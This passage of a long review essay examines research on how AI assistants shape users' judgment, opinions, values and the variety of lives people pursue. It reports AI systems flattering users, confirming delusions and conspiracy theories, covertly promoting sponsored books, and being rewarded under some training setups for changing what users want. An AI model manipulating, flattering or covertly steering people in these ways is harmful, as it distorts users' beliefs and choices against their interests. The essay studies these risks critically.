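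A similar study of trainee chemistry teachers, *GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education*, compared students who prepared for class using AI with students who prepared by reading. The reading group again designed better lessons, but the AI group had a more positive attitude to learning. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they regulated their own learning, and the effect on their awareness of critical thinking was only marginal.

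The two studies suggest that people may miss an improvement they would otherwise have made, while enjoying the process more. Neither shows that judgment declined. Both are small educational comparisons and so provide only weak evidence, but their results point in the same direction as the Turkish trial's.

The Institute cites other studies to support its fear. It reports that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI assistants while believing they were faster, and that people who knew more about AI judged their own AI-assisted performance less accurately. If so, people can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. But both findings concern work done with AI, so they are not evidence about what people can do without it. The Institute nevertheless concludes that the people most involved with AI were most wrong about its effect on their independent abilities.

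Broader reviews support a more limited worry. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) summarises research showing that general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT can harm critical thinking when students use them without guidance and skip the struggle that would have taught them a skill. Microsoft sells such tools, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem. FutureEd, an American education policy organisation, describes a June 2026 working paper, not yet peer reviewed, as further evidence that students are skipping the mental work that leads to learning.

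However, *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 study of disadvantaged students, concluded that AI mentoring can help them manage their own learning if the system refuses to supply answers and keeps asking about strategy and reflection. Tocqueville, whom the Cosmos Institute quotes against Sunstein, left room for this kind of help. He feared a mild, watchful power that would keep people in childhood forever, and contrasted it with a parent's power, which aims to prepare children for adulthood.

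### What a study of choosing ends would measure

An adviser can be good at mathematics, programming or lesson planning without being good at choosing ends. A student who can't solve an equation will find out when someone marks the exam, but the lawyer may never find out whether she was right to become a nurse. Two thoughtful people in her position might choose differently without either being wrong. The tutor in the Turkish school could give good hints because teachers had supplied the solutions, but nobody could supply one for the lawyer's choice.

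This could count for or against the Institute. People may become worse at choosing ends much faster than they become worse at algebra, because they get no sign that they are out of practice. Or they may hardly become worse at all, because they can't avoid practising. A woman with an excellent adviser still has to live with her colleagues, her children and her moods, and she learns something about her ends from that.

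To find out, researchers would have to follow people with a real decision ahead of them, such as school leavers or workers thinking of changing occupation. They could give some an assistant that recommends, others one that informs and asks questions, and the rest none. After a year or more, they would take the assistants away and see how everyone handled a new decision. They would also need to test everyone's judgment at the start, to distinguish people who had lost it from people who had never developed it.

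It is hard to know what to score, but researchers could measure how people respond to reasons. They could test whether a participant notices when something she has said matters to her counts against the option she favours, and whether she changes her mind when she learns a relevant fact but not when someone merely rewords the question. They could ask her to describe a life she has turned down in terms that people who live it would accept. Some years later, they could check whether she has come to regard any of her decisions as a mistake without anyone suggesting it to her. Counting how many people changed course would not help, because some should change and some shouldn't. Measuring contentment would not help either, because the manager whose assistant steered him without his noticing was also content.

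A person might score well on all this and still make a terrible choice, so the results would measure her ability to revise her ends, not how good those ends are. Kymlicka thought people needed this ability in case they were wrong about their ends.

The same study could test Sunstein's claim that delegation saves effort for what matters. If people who let an engine choose their insurance use the time they save to think about their work or their marriages, they should do better on these measures than people who choose their own. If they do worse, that would suggest that choosing insurance is useful practice.

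Age would matter a great deal. A fifty-year-old who has made decisions for thirty years may lose little by handing some of them over, but a fifteen-year-old may be handing over decisions he has never learned to make. The Institute's warning is mainly about a generation that grows up with choice engines, so a proper test would have to follow adolescents into adulthood, by which time the engines they started with would be long out of date.

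## How far AI systems change what people want

An adviser can weaken people's judgment without changing what they want. But an AI system can also change what its users want, and some training methods reward this even if nobody intended it.

### Why changing the user can pay

In an invented example, a system chooses what to show a man each week, and its reward is the number of times he clicks. If it shows him what he already likes, it averages 0.6 clicks a week for as long as he uses it. If it shows him something else, it averages only 0.3 at first, but after ten weeks he has come to like the new material so much that the system gets an average of 0.9 clicks in every later week.

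Over ten periods, the system earns 6 clicks by serving his existing taste and 3 by changing it. Over twenty, it earns 12 either way. Over a hundred, it earns 60 by serving his taste and 84 by changing it.

Training that counted only the first ten periods would favour leaving his taste as it is, while training that counted all hundred would favour changing it, even if the designers never thought about his taste. The result also depends on how long he stays. If he left after fifteen periods, serving his existing taste would have earned 9 clicks and changing it only 7.5.

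The numbers would be the same whether the new material was string quartets, for which he was later grateful, or gambling tips. A reward based on clicks does not always lead to harm, but it is just as high when the change in what a person wants is bad for them.

The AI researcher Micah Carroll and colleagues developed this idea formally between 2022 and 2024. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that the usual methods for making AI systems serve people's wishes assume those wishes stay fixed. If the wishes change, the methods can implicitly reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not truly want. The paper adapts a standard mathematical model of decisions made in steps, so that the system's actions can change a person's preferences as well as their situation.

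Rewarding a system over a shorter period can partly reduce unwanted influence, as it does in the illustration. But the paper compares eight definitions of what it would mean to serve someone whose preferences change, and finds that each either leans towards unwanted influence or is too cautious. The contented manager's case raised much the same problem, since we could not tell from either his earlier or his later wants whether the year had done him good.

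Companies train AI assistants somewhat differently. In a common method, people choose between replies, and a second model learns to predict their choices and scores the assistant's replies during training. Those choices mostly record what someone liked at the time, so this training counts only the earliest periods in the illustration and should favour pleasing people as they are. The longer period matters again if a company tries several versions of its assistant and keeps the one that holds its users for the most months. Nobody in the company would need to know why that version did so well. This is a reason to check whether assistants change people's wants in order to please them more easily later, but recent studies of commercial assistants do not show one doing so.

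### Flattery and memory

If training favours pleasing people as they are, we should expect assistants to flatter them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, defines flattery as inappropriate agreement, which excludes agreeing with a true claim or respecting a real preference. In the three collections of human judgments it examines, the preferred reply was usually about as agreeable as the rejected one. When the two differed, people favoured the more agreeable reply by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The margin was often largest when agreement was appropriate. So human ratings probably encourage flattery less than many people suppose.

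Memory had a larger effect. When the researchers put a profile of the user before the user's question, as an assistant with memory might, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. It also rose after an earlier conversation with a different user, so knowing the particular user was not the only cause.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that the effect of giving a model information about its user depends on the kind of conversation. They gave nine models invented descriptions of users, and the models became more emotionally supportive. When users asked for personal advice, the models also questioned more often how the users described their problem. But in debates, the models became more open to the user's position. In simulated ten-round arguments, models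 abandoned their position more often when the objections were based on the other side's personal experience than when the objections were general.

This could matter a good deal to the lawyer who is thinking about nursing. An assistant that knows her may challenge her when she asks a plain question about her career, but give way when she chats with it every evening as she would with a friend and defends whatever she thinks that day. It might agree on Monday that she should leave the law and on Thursday that she should stay.

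An assistant's memory could also tie her to her old goals. If it has stored that she wants to become a partner, the assistant may treat her doubts as obstacles and help her overcome them. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) lists such "value lock-in" and psychological manipulation among the dangers of personal assistants. She still argues for these assistants because models trained on average preferences serve unusual people badly, and she thinks limits on personalization can manage the risks.

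These tests measured models' replies, not how those replies affect the people who read them. Kelley and Riedl cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that flattery leads people to see their own conduct as more righteous and makes them less willing to repair a quarrel. This finding is more relevant to people's ends than it may seem, since people can lose a friendship over an unrepaired quarrel.

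### Opinions on an issue

Studies of how AI affects its users measure several kinds of change. A person may change their opinion on an issue, such as whether the death penalty should be legal. They may come to want something in the moment, such as a particular book. Or they may change one of the ends they live for, such as a vocation or a faith. Someone can change their mind about the death penalty, or buy a thriller instead of a biography, without changing any of these ends.

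Researchers have studied opinions the most. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and published their plans for each before collecting the data. In three of the experiments, participants rated a proposal about UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. They did not know which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

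The AI systems moved people by about 13 points compared with the control group. Ordinary people recruited online moved them by 4.7 points, and professional canvassers by 6.9. Elite debaters, including four former world champions, moved them by 8.3, even though they had chosen the issues, prepared for weeks and could win £1,000. Coaching from the AI that had outperformed them did not reliably improve their results.

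The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. The number of claims predicted how far people's views shifted, but accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell who had misinformed them. Participants were responding to what looked like reasons, which is better than giving in because they were tired. But people who weigh reasons well should be harder to persuade with false ones.

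Most of the effect had faded when the researchers wrote to everyone again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. In this follow-up, 2,782 people from these three experiments rated the same proposals. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than the original experiments. Even so, it shows that a single conversation can still have a small effect months later.

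Distrust can also weaken an AI's influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. ChatGPT tried to persuade them of the view most economists hold on an economic policy question. Some had first read that it had learned from sources that favoured the opposing party. ChatGPT was less persuasive to people who suspected it of political bias.

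In the experiment reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about what social media does to society, some with an AI writing assistant set up to suggest text that favoured one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people who used the assistant were twice as likely as people who wrote alone to produce a paragraph favouring that side. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

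*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026, reports two further experiments with 2,582 people in all. The issues included the death penalty, standardized tests in schools and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey after the task, people who had written with a biased assistant expressed attitudes closer to its position. The shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even in people who did not accept the suggested text, according to *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news.

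Bhat (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, suggests how this happens, based on interviews with 19 people and 1,291 writing sessions. People who write with an assistant spend much of their effort reading its suggestions and deciding whether to accept them, and less on coming up with their own ideas. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text. They were choosing, as Humboldt wanted learners to do, but from suggestions that someone had biased towards one side.

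In each of these experiments, the researchers told the AI to persuade or gave it a bias, so the results show what AI can do to opinions when someone wants it to. They are weaker evidence about an ordinary assistant with no such instructions.

### Wants of the moment

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change what people choose for themselves. In two experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers browsed a real catalogue and picked a book to receive. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine, and the others used a chatbot that promoted the sponsored books in different ways.

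The researchers measured detection by asking people whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed nothing.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
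| Chatbot, sponsored books first but neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Since a fifth of the books were sponsored, someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one 20 per cent of the time. Putting sponsored books first made little difference. But people who used the persuasive chatbot were nearly three times as likely to choose a sponsored book as people who used the search engine, and the warning and labels did not reduce this by a statistically significant amount.

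Participants could then keep the book or take a dollar. In each group, between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, and the differences between groups were not significant. People whom the chatbot had persuaded therefore valued their books about as much as other people did, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to say they would read it.

The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. This is close to telling the manager about the pattern in his assistant's replies. In the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, so most still wanted it.

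But the test was easy to pass, because the alternative was a dollar, not another book. Someone who came looking for a history of Rome and left with a sponsored thriller might prefer the thriller to a dollar and still wish she had the history. To find out how many people were in that position, the researchers would have had to let participants choose again from the catalogue.

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues studied another momentary want, the desire to give to charity. After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and people who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another pound and could no longer detect an effect of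 either conversation, so the experiment did not show that the AI had made people more generous in the long run.

### Moral judgments and values

Moral views are closer to people's ends than policy views or shopping choices are, because they help people decide what is worth living for. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral certain actions were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. Each participant then discussed four cases with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects.

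The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone had rated an action above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. The high ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation, and were 6.8 about two weeks later. The low ratings, which only 26 of the participants had given, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of cases discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed. Persuasion had an inconsistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer.

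People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one next time, even if nobody tries to persuade them. The chatbot always pushed ratings in that direction, so this tendency could explain some of the change. The neutral cases do not fully rule this out, because their average started near the middle of the scale and drift from the two ends would have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did rule it out, but the test would have been stronger if the chatbot had sometimes pushed high ratings higher.

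They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because they found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person. Ratings of eight cases are also not the same as a person's moral values, since someone who becomes more lenient about one manager's favouritism may care about fairness as much as before.

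*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) comes closest to measuring people's ends. It uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges human values in a circle with conflicting values on opposite sides. Participants reported which values mattered most to them before, during and after a task in which they used an AI system. While using any of the three commercial systems tested, people gave more weight to openness to change and self-enhancement (such as achievement and power), and less to conservation (tradition and security) and concern for others. The shift had receded by the next task. People's values did not become detectably more alike.

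The systems here were supposed to support people's decisions without directing them, so the study is better evidence about ordinary use than experiments in which the AI was told to persuade. For a short time, people cared more about change and about themselves, so someone deciding whether to leave a family business, for example, would have been more willing to go.

### Influence in real conversations

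In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million ordinary conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The paper defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that she has false beliefs, makes value judgments that are not true to her values, or acts against them.

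The researchers could seldom tell what someone's values were from a transcript, so they mostly counted conversations with the *potential* to disempower. A conversation had the potential to distort beliefs if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion. It had the potential to distort value judgments or actions if the user left moral verdicts or important personal decisions to Claude. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common, occurring in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

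These rates are low, but at a hundred million conversations a day, the most common kind would still occur about 76,000 times. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. So the problem is much more common when people are talking about what they want from life.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, and found distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others had ended relationships because of conspiracy theories Claude had endorsed.

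The study detected no case in which someone's value judgments had actually been distorted. But its method could detect one only if the user recognised it and expressed regret in the same conversation. Someone whose values had really changed would probably feel no regret, for the same reason that the contented manager says the year did him good. So finding no cases is almost no evidence of how often people's values change.

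All of these figures depend on automated classification. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and another graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test sample, the screening kept almost 90 per cent of the relevant conversations. Over 95 per cent of the grades were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard, because a mild case that the model graded as moderate would count as agreement, and the 8 per cent figure depends on where the line between mild and moderate falls. Sharma and colleagues say that the method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they could not follow anyone over time.

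In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential to disempower users got more approval than average. Conversations in which people had acted against their values got much less, presumably because those people knew they had done so. The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential to disempower users rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not tell whether the models or the people leaving ratings had changed.

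Sharma and colleagues then used a model of the kind that scores replies during training to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts. They had designed the prompts to invite disempowering answers. The replies the model picked were about as disempowering as the others. This fits what the Meta researchers found about flattery. Ordinary training seems to encourage such replies only weakly, but it also does little to discourage them.

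### What can be inferred about ends

None of these studies measured what people lived for before and after a year of talking to an AI assistant. We can only infer the effects on people's ends from the effects on their opinions, passing wants and reported values, and there are reasons to expect either smaller or larger effects on ends.

An end is usually harder to change than an opinion. Nobody relies on a man's view of a tax, but the lawyer's clients, colleagues and habits all make it harder for her to change course, and she has spent years finding reasons to value her work. If a 14-minute conversation leaves a shift of only 2 points in an opinion that people lose nothing by changing, we should not expect one conversation to change a vocation much.

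But people talk to AI assistants more than once. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 2 points and the effects added up, ten conversations would have an effect of 20 points. They may not add up, because an assistant would soon run out of new arguments, and Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on this. The effect in their study may have faded because participants went back to friends, newspapers and other influences. Someone who consults an assistant every evening never has that long a break from it.

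The people in the experiments were also talking to strangers about subjects the researchers had chosen. The lawyer would be asking an assistant she trusted about her own life, at a time when she was already in doubt. People may be much easier to influence when their ends are unsettled than when they are firm. The figures for relationships in the Claude study suggest that many people hand over such decisions, but the figures do not show how many came to want something different.

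A temporary shift in values can also have lasting effects on how people live, because some decisions are hard to reverse. If openness to change mattered more to the lawyer for an hour, and she resigned in that hour, she would have no practice to go back to even if the shift were gone by morning. Similarly, an angry message can end a friendship. The lawyer might then come to value her new life for its own sake. The measured effects seem more likely to change people's ends in this way than by slowly rewriting their deepest values, and this route would be easier to study.

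The evidence does not show whether AI makes people change their ends more often or less. An assistant that flatters users and remembers their old goals could keep them attached to those goals, but one that gave a lawyer, in fifteen minutes, thirty good reasons to become a nurse could persuade her to change careers. The effect probably depends on how a company has built its assistant and on what the user brings to it. To find out, researchers would have to ask people about their vocations, faiths and friendships before they began to rely on an assistant, and again some years later. They would need the earlier answers in writing, because people can't report losing an end if they didn't notice the loss.

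## Whether AI narrows the range of lives people see and try

An assistant could give every user good advice that they are free to refuse, and still harm their society by giving them all much the same advice. Humboldt's variety of situations depends on how many different lives there are around a person, which no one can supply alone. So it matters whether millions of people who consult a few similar systems will see and try fewer ways of living.

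### Thirty trials or three

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each untried way of life has a 5 per cent chance of improving on the usual one. If three people each try a different one, the chance that at least one finds an improvement is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. If thirty people do so, it is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. If all thirty try the same one, it is 5 per cent.

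Suppose also that the usual life is worth 10 to the person living it, an improvement is worth 12 and a failure is worth 6. Someone who tries a new life can expect about 6.3, so an adviser who cared only about the person asking would always recommend the usual life. Thirty people who ignored this advice could expect to lose about 111 between them, but they would have a 79 per cent chance of finding a life that a thousand other people could take up, each gaining 2. The society could therefore expect to do worse if all thirty followed the advice, even though it was right for each of them.

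Nobody can really score lives like this, and if Mill was right that a life, like a pair of boots, has to fit the person, many of the thousand would find that the new life did not fit them. People whom the usual life suits badly lose least by experimenting. If an assistant talks them out of it, everyone else loses the chance to learn from the experiments that would have required the least sacrifice.

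### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to 25 language models, 50 times each. They compared the answers by a common method, in which software turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A score near 0 means the texts have little in common, and 1 means their lists match. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, averaging from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the same company both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

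For comparison, Jiang and colleagues noted that answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2 for similarity. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy, because any two answers to the same request share a subject and often a format. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* also describes the comparison with unrelated requests as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

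The two groups also disagree about metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the models' answers fell into two main groups, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and found that 80.5 per cent mentioned a river. Some answers offered several comparisons. Sculptors (18.4 per cent) and pickpockets (16.4 per cent) were both more common than weavers (13.6 per cent), and there were many rarer comparisons, such as glaciers and candles. Time was still among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. So the models used more metaphors than Jiang and colleagues described, but mostly used one. Jiang and colleagues did not ask any people for metaphors, and perhaps most people would say "river" too.

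In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different companies. In one test, they had to list unusual uses for objects such as a fork. Individually, the models were about as original as the people, but the average distance between two people's lists was 0.74, and between two models' lists only 0.46. The gap shrank but remained when Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word answers, which rules out most differences of style. Telling the models to be as original as possible, and promising them $200 for the top score, raised the average distance between their lists to 0.58. The models were from 2024, and uses for a fork are very different from ways to live, but the result suggests that people would not get a human range of ideas just by using different companies' assistants.

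### A hundred people with the same question

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compares product ideas from students on a design course with ideas from language models. The products had to appeal to college students and cost less than $50. Potential customers were more willing to buy the models' products, which were seven times as likely as the students' to rank in the top tenth, but the models' ideas were much more alike. The researchers then tried several ways of getting more variety and scored each set of ideas by subtracting its average similarity from 1.

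| Source of the ideas | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, told to answer as various invented people | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, asked for many ideas in one session | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, told twice to make its ideas bolder | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, asked for one idea in each separate session | 0.452 |

The lowest score is the most relevant here. A model that lists many ideas in one session can avoid repeating itself, but one that starts afresh each time can't see what it has already suggested. If a hundred people separately ask an assistant what to do after a redundancy, it can give them all the same answer without any of them knowing.

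Real people would also mention something about themselves, so their conversations would be more like those with the invented people, such as the nursing student working night shifts. How varied the advice is may therefore depend on how much each person says. Pooling the four models also nearly matched the students, which is more encouraging than Wenger and Kenett's result. But the two studies used different tasks and models, and three of the four models scored at least 0.75 on their own, so pooling could add little.

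The students' ideas that were least like any of the models' ideas also tended to be less popular with customers, so much of the extra variety was in ideas that would have failed, as most trials do in the illustration. Terwiesch and colleagues explain that this hardly matters in product design, because a company can discard its bad ideas and only the best one counts. But a person cannot get back three years spent in a way of life that turned out badly. A society therefore has less right to expect its members to experiment than a company has to expect it of its designers, and more reason to make sure that people can leave a way of life that isn't working.

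### Writing and judging alike

People also produce more uniform work when they use AI as a helper. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the results of 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People who worked with AI had more creative ideas than people who worked alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. But their ideas were less varied, by 0.86 of a standard deviation, a large difference that comes from only six results.

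In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, a question that bears on what people aim for in life. The researchers let 55 of them, chosen at random, use a chatbot as they liked. Those who had it write much of the text produced nearly 70 per cent more essays that took no side, and more of them said that the result was uncreative and not in their own voice. However, participants chose how heavily to use the chatbot, and those with no firm view about money may have been more willing to let it write the essay. In that case, the chatbot did not make them neutral.

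The researchers' other experiment avoids this problem. They compared how students and three models revised 86 students' essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, using the same expert comments. The students made small changes in many directions, while all three models made larger changes in the same direction and produced essays unlike any the students had written. The models altered the meaning even when the researchers asked them only to correct the grammar. People with different views of self-driving cars could therefore end up with much more similar essays after asking a model for minor edits.

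People also need to recognise a better way of living when someone else tries it, and they may miss it if they all judge by the same standards. Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews of papers submitted to a major AI conference in 2026. About a fifth of the reviews came largely from AI, and these gave less weight to a paper's clarity and significance and scored papers about a point higher than the other reviews did. Reviewers who use AI may differ from other reviewers anyway, so this is weaker evidence than the essay experiment.

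### The lock-in hypothesis

If models learn from what people write, and people's writing and judgments then move towards the models', the two may keep reinforcing each other. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop can lock a population into false beliefs that new evidence hardly changes.

They first show how this could happen in a mathematical model. A group of people try to estimate a quantity, and each gathers new evidence in every round. An AI combines their estimates, giving each a certain weight, and reports the result back to them. Each person then gives the AI's estimate a certain weight in updating their own. People treat the AI as an independent source, so they don't notice that they are partly hearing their own opinion again, and they become more confident than their evidence allows. The AI's next estimate includes this extra confidence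 and passes it back to them.

The outcome depends on the number of people multiplied by both weights. With 100 people and weights of 0.05, the product is 0.25, so the echo dies away and everyone eventually reaches the truth. With 100 people and weights of 0.2, the product is 4. The borrowed confidence then grows faster than the real evidence, and errors from the early rounds, when nobody knew much, become permanent. Qiu and colleagues prove that when the product is above 1, the group will almost certainly never reach the truth. They add that people tend to give less weight to each member of a larger group, so the product for an assistant with millions of users need not be far above 1.

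This is a theory about false beliefs, so it applies less directly to ways of life. In the model, everyone ends up with the same estimate even when things go well, which is fine if they are estimating a quantity. But if farming and weaving are both worthwhile, a society where everyone correctly concludes that farming is good and takes it up has still lost a worthwhile way of life.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority on contested questions, such as whether a falling population is good for the young. Their opinions were mixed at first but converged near one extreme. But the same small language model simulated both the people and the authority, so they may have agreed more readily than humans would.

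Their evidence from real people comes from a year of conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models on a public website. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what the users wrote. This variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the website switched to a newer model version. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures of variety fell after the updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

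Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why variety dropped at those dates, and they call their evidence preliminary. The evidence also covers only what people typed. A woman who stops asking a chatbot about religion may be discussing it with her sister instead.

### What an assistant can add

There is also a good case that AI widens the range of lives people know about, because it makes those lives much easier to learn about. In *AI and Individuality*, Cyril Hédoin quotes the philosopher Carlo Cordasco on how AI changed his research. Cordasco can now sketch an argument and test the main objections in an afternoon instead of a fortnight, so he explores many more ideas. He also finds it easier to drop the bad ones because he has put so little work into them, but he thinks he may have become worse at defending a position in conversation. This is one man's account of his own work, but the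 lawyer could explore nursing in the same way. In an afternoon she could learn what a night shift involves and why some nurses leave, which once required knowing a nurse.

People whose surroundings offer few options should benefit most. The child with a gift for mathematics, in a village where nobody knows algebra, could now learn it from an assistant. A teenager in a strict religious community could ask about other faiths without any adult finding out. None of these studies recruited people like them, so they don't show how large the benefit is. Some of the evidence fits the hopeful view. Variety rose among the GPT-3.5 users, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have been learning to use the models for more things. In the study of people's values during tasks with AI systems, users briefly cared more about openness to change, and their values did not become detectably more alike.

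Easier exploration may also reduce the number of trials a society needs, if people can rule out the worst lives before trying them. In the illustration, thirty trials with a 5 per cent chance of success would find an improvement about as often as fifteen with a 10 per cent chance or three with a 40 per cent chance. An assistant might raise the chance to 10 per cent by pointing out obvious mistakes. Raising it to 40 per cent seems beyond any adviser whose knowledge comes from lives that people have already led.

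An AI assistant can show each person more ways of life while reducing the number that survive in a country. Suppose the people in each of ten villages share a way of life and know no other. An assistant describes the same three city lives to all of them. Every villager now knows four ways of life instead of one, which Mill would have welcomed. If nearly everyone picks one of the three, the country will have three ways of life instead of ten. Galston would regret that, and the villagers' grandchildren would have fewer ways of life to compare.

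An assistant can also describe a way of life without making it available. Raz's adequate range of options depends on practices that other people keep going, so someone who learns about monastic life from an assistant can try it only if there are still monasteries to join. Hédoin treats the adoption of AI as an experiment in living, and thinks we should be sceptical about our predictions of how it will turn out. The experiment is unusual because almost everyone is joining at once, so there may be few people living without AI to compare with.

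### Tailoring to the individual

One remedy for uniform advice is to fit it to each person. Gârbacea notes that models trained on pooled preferences tend to describe a Western wedding when someone asks what a wedding looks like. An assistant that knew its user came from a Punjabi family could give a more fitting description, and advice fitted to a million different people should vary more than advice fitted to their average. The study of product ideas supports this, since giving the model different invented people as starting points made its ideas nearly as varied as those of humans.

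But a record of past tastes is a poor guide to what someone might come to want. Gârbacea concedes that a system that satisfies people's present preferences too well may remove the friction that leads them to reconsider. Suppose an assistant holds each of thirty people to their past tastes, which all differ. The thirty remain as different from one another as before, so a measure of variety between people would not fall. Yet none of them tries anything new, so none has a chance of finding an improvement.

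Qiu and colleagues argue that tailoring only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Under their formula, though, the small ones seem harder to get stuck in. For one person with her own assistant, the product includes only the two weights, so it is 0.04 when both are 0.2. It can exceed 1 only if she gives the assistant's views more weight than her own, or if the assistant gives hers more weight than its other evidence. An assistant built mainly to please her might well give her views that much weight.

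Gârbacea proposes that companies tailor assistants within limits and require them to show people some unfamiliar views. She notes that many people do not want to be trapped in a filter bubble, and that a system could learn this preference along with their others. Whether such an assistant restored variety would depend on where the unfamiliar views came from, since showing everyone the same few would again push people in the same direction. In the study of product ideas, asking the model to speak for more eccentric characters, including Martians, made its ideas less like the students' ideas, but they remained similar to one another.

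### Occupations, beliefs and households

These studies examined texts, ideas and answers to test questions. None recorded which occupations people entered, whom they lived with or what they believed a year later, so how far the findings apply to the way people live is a matter of judgment.

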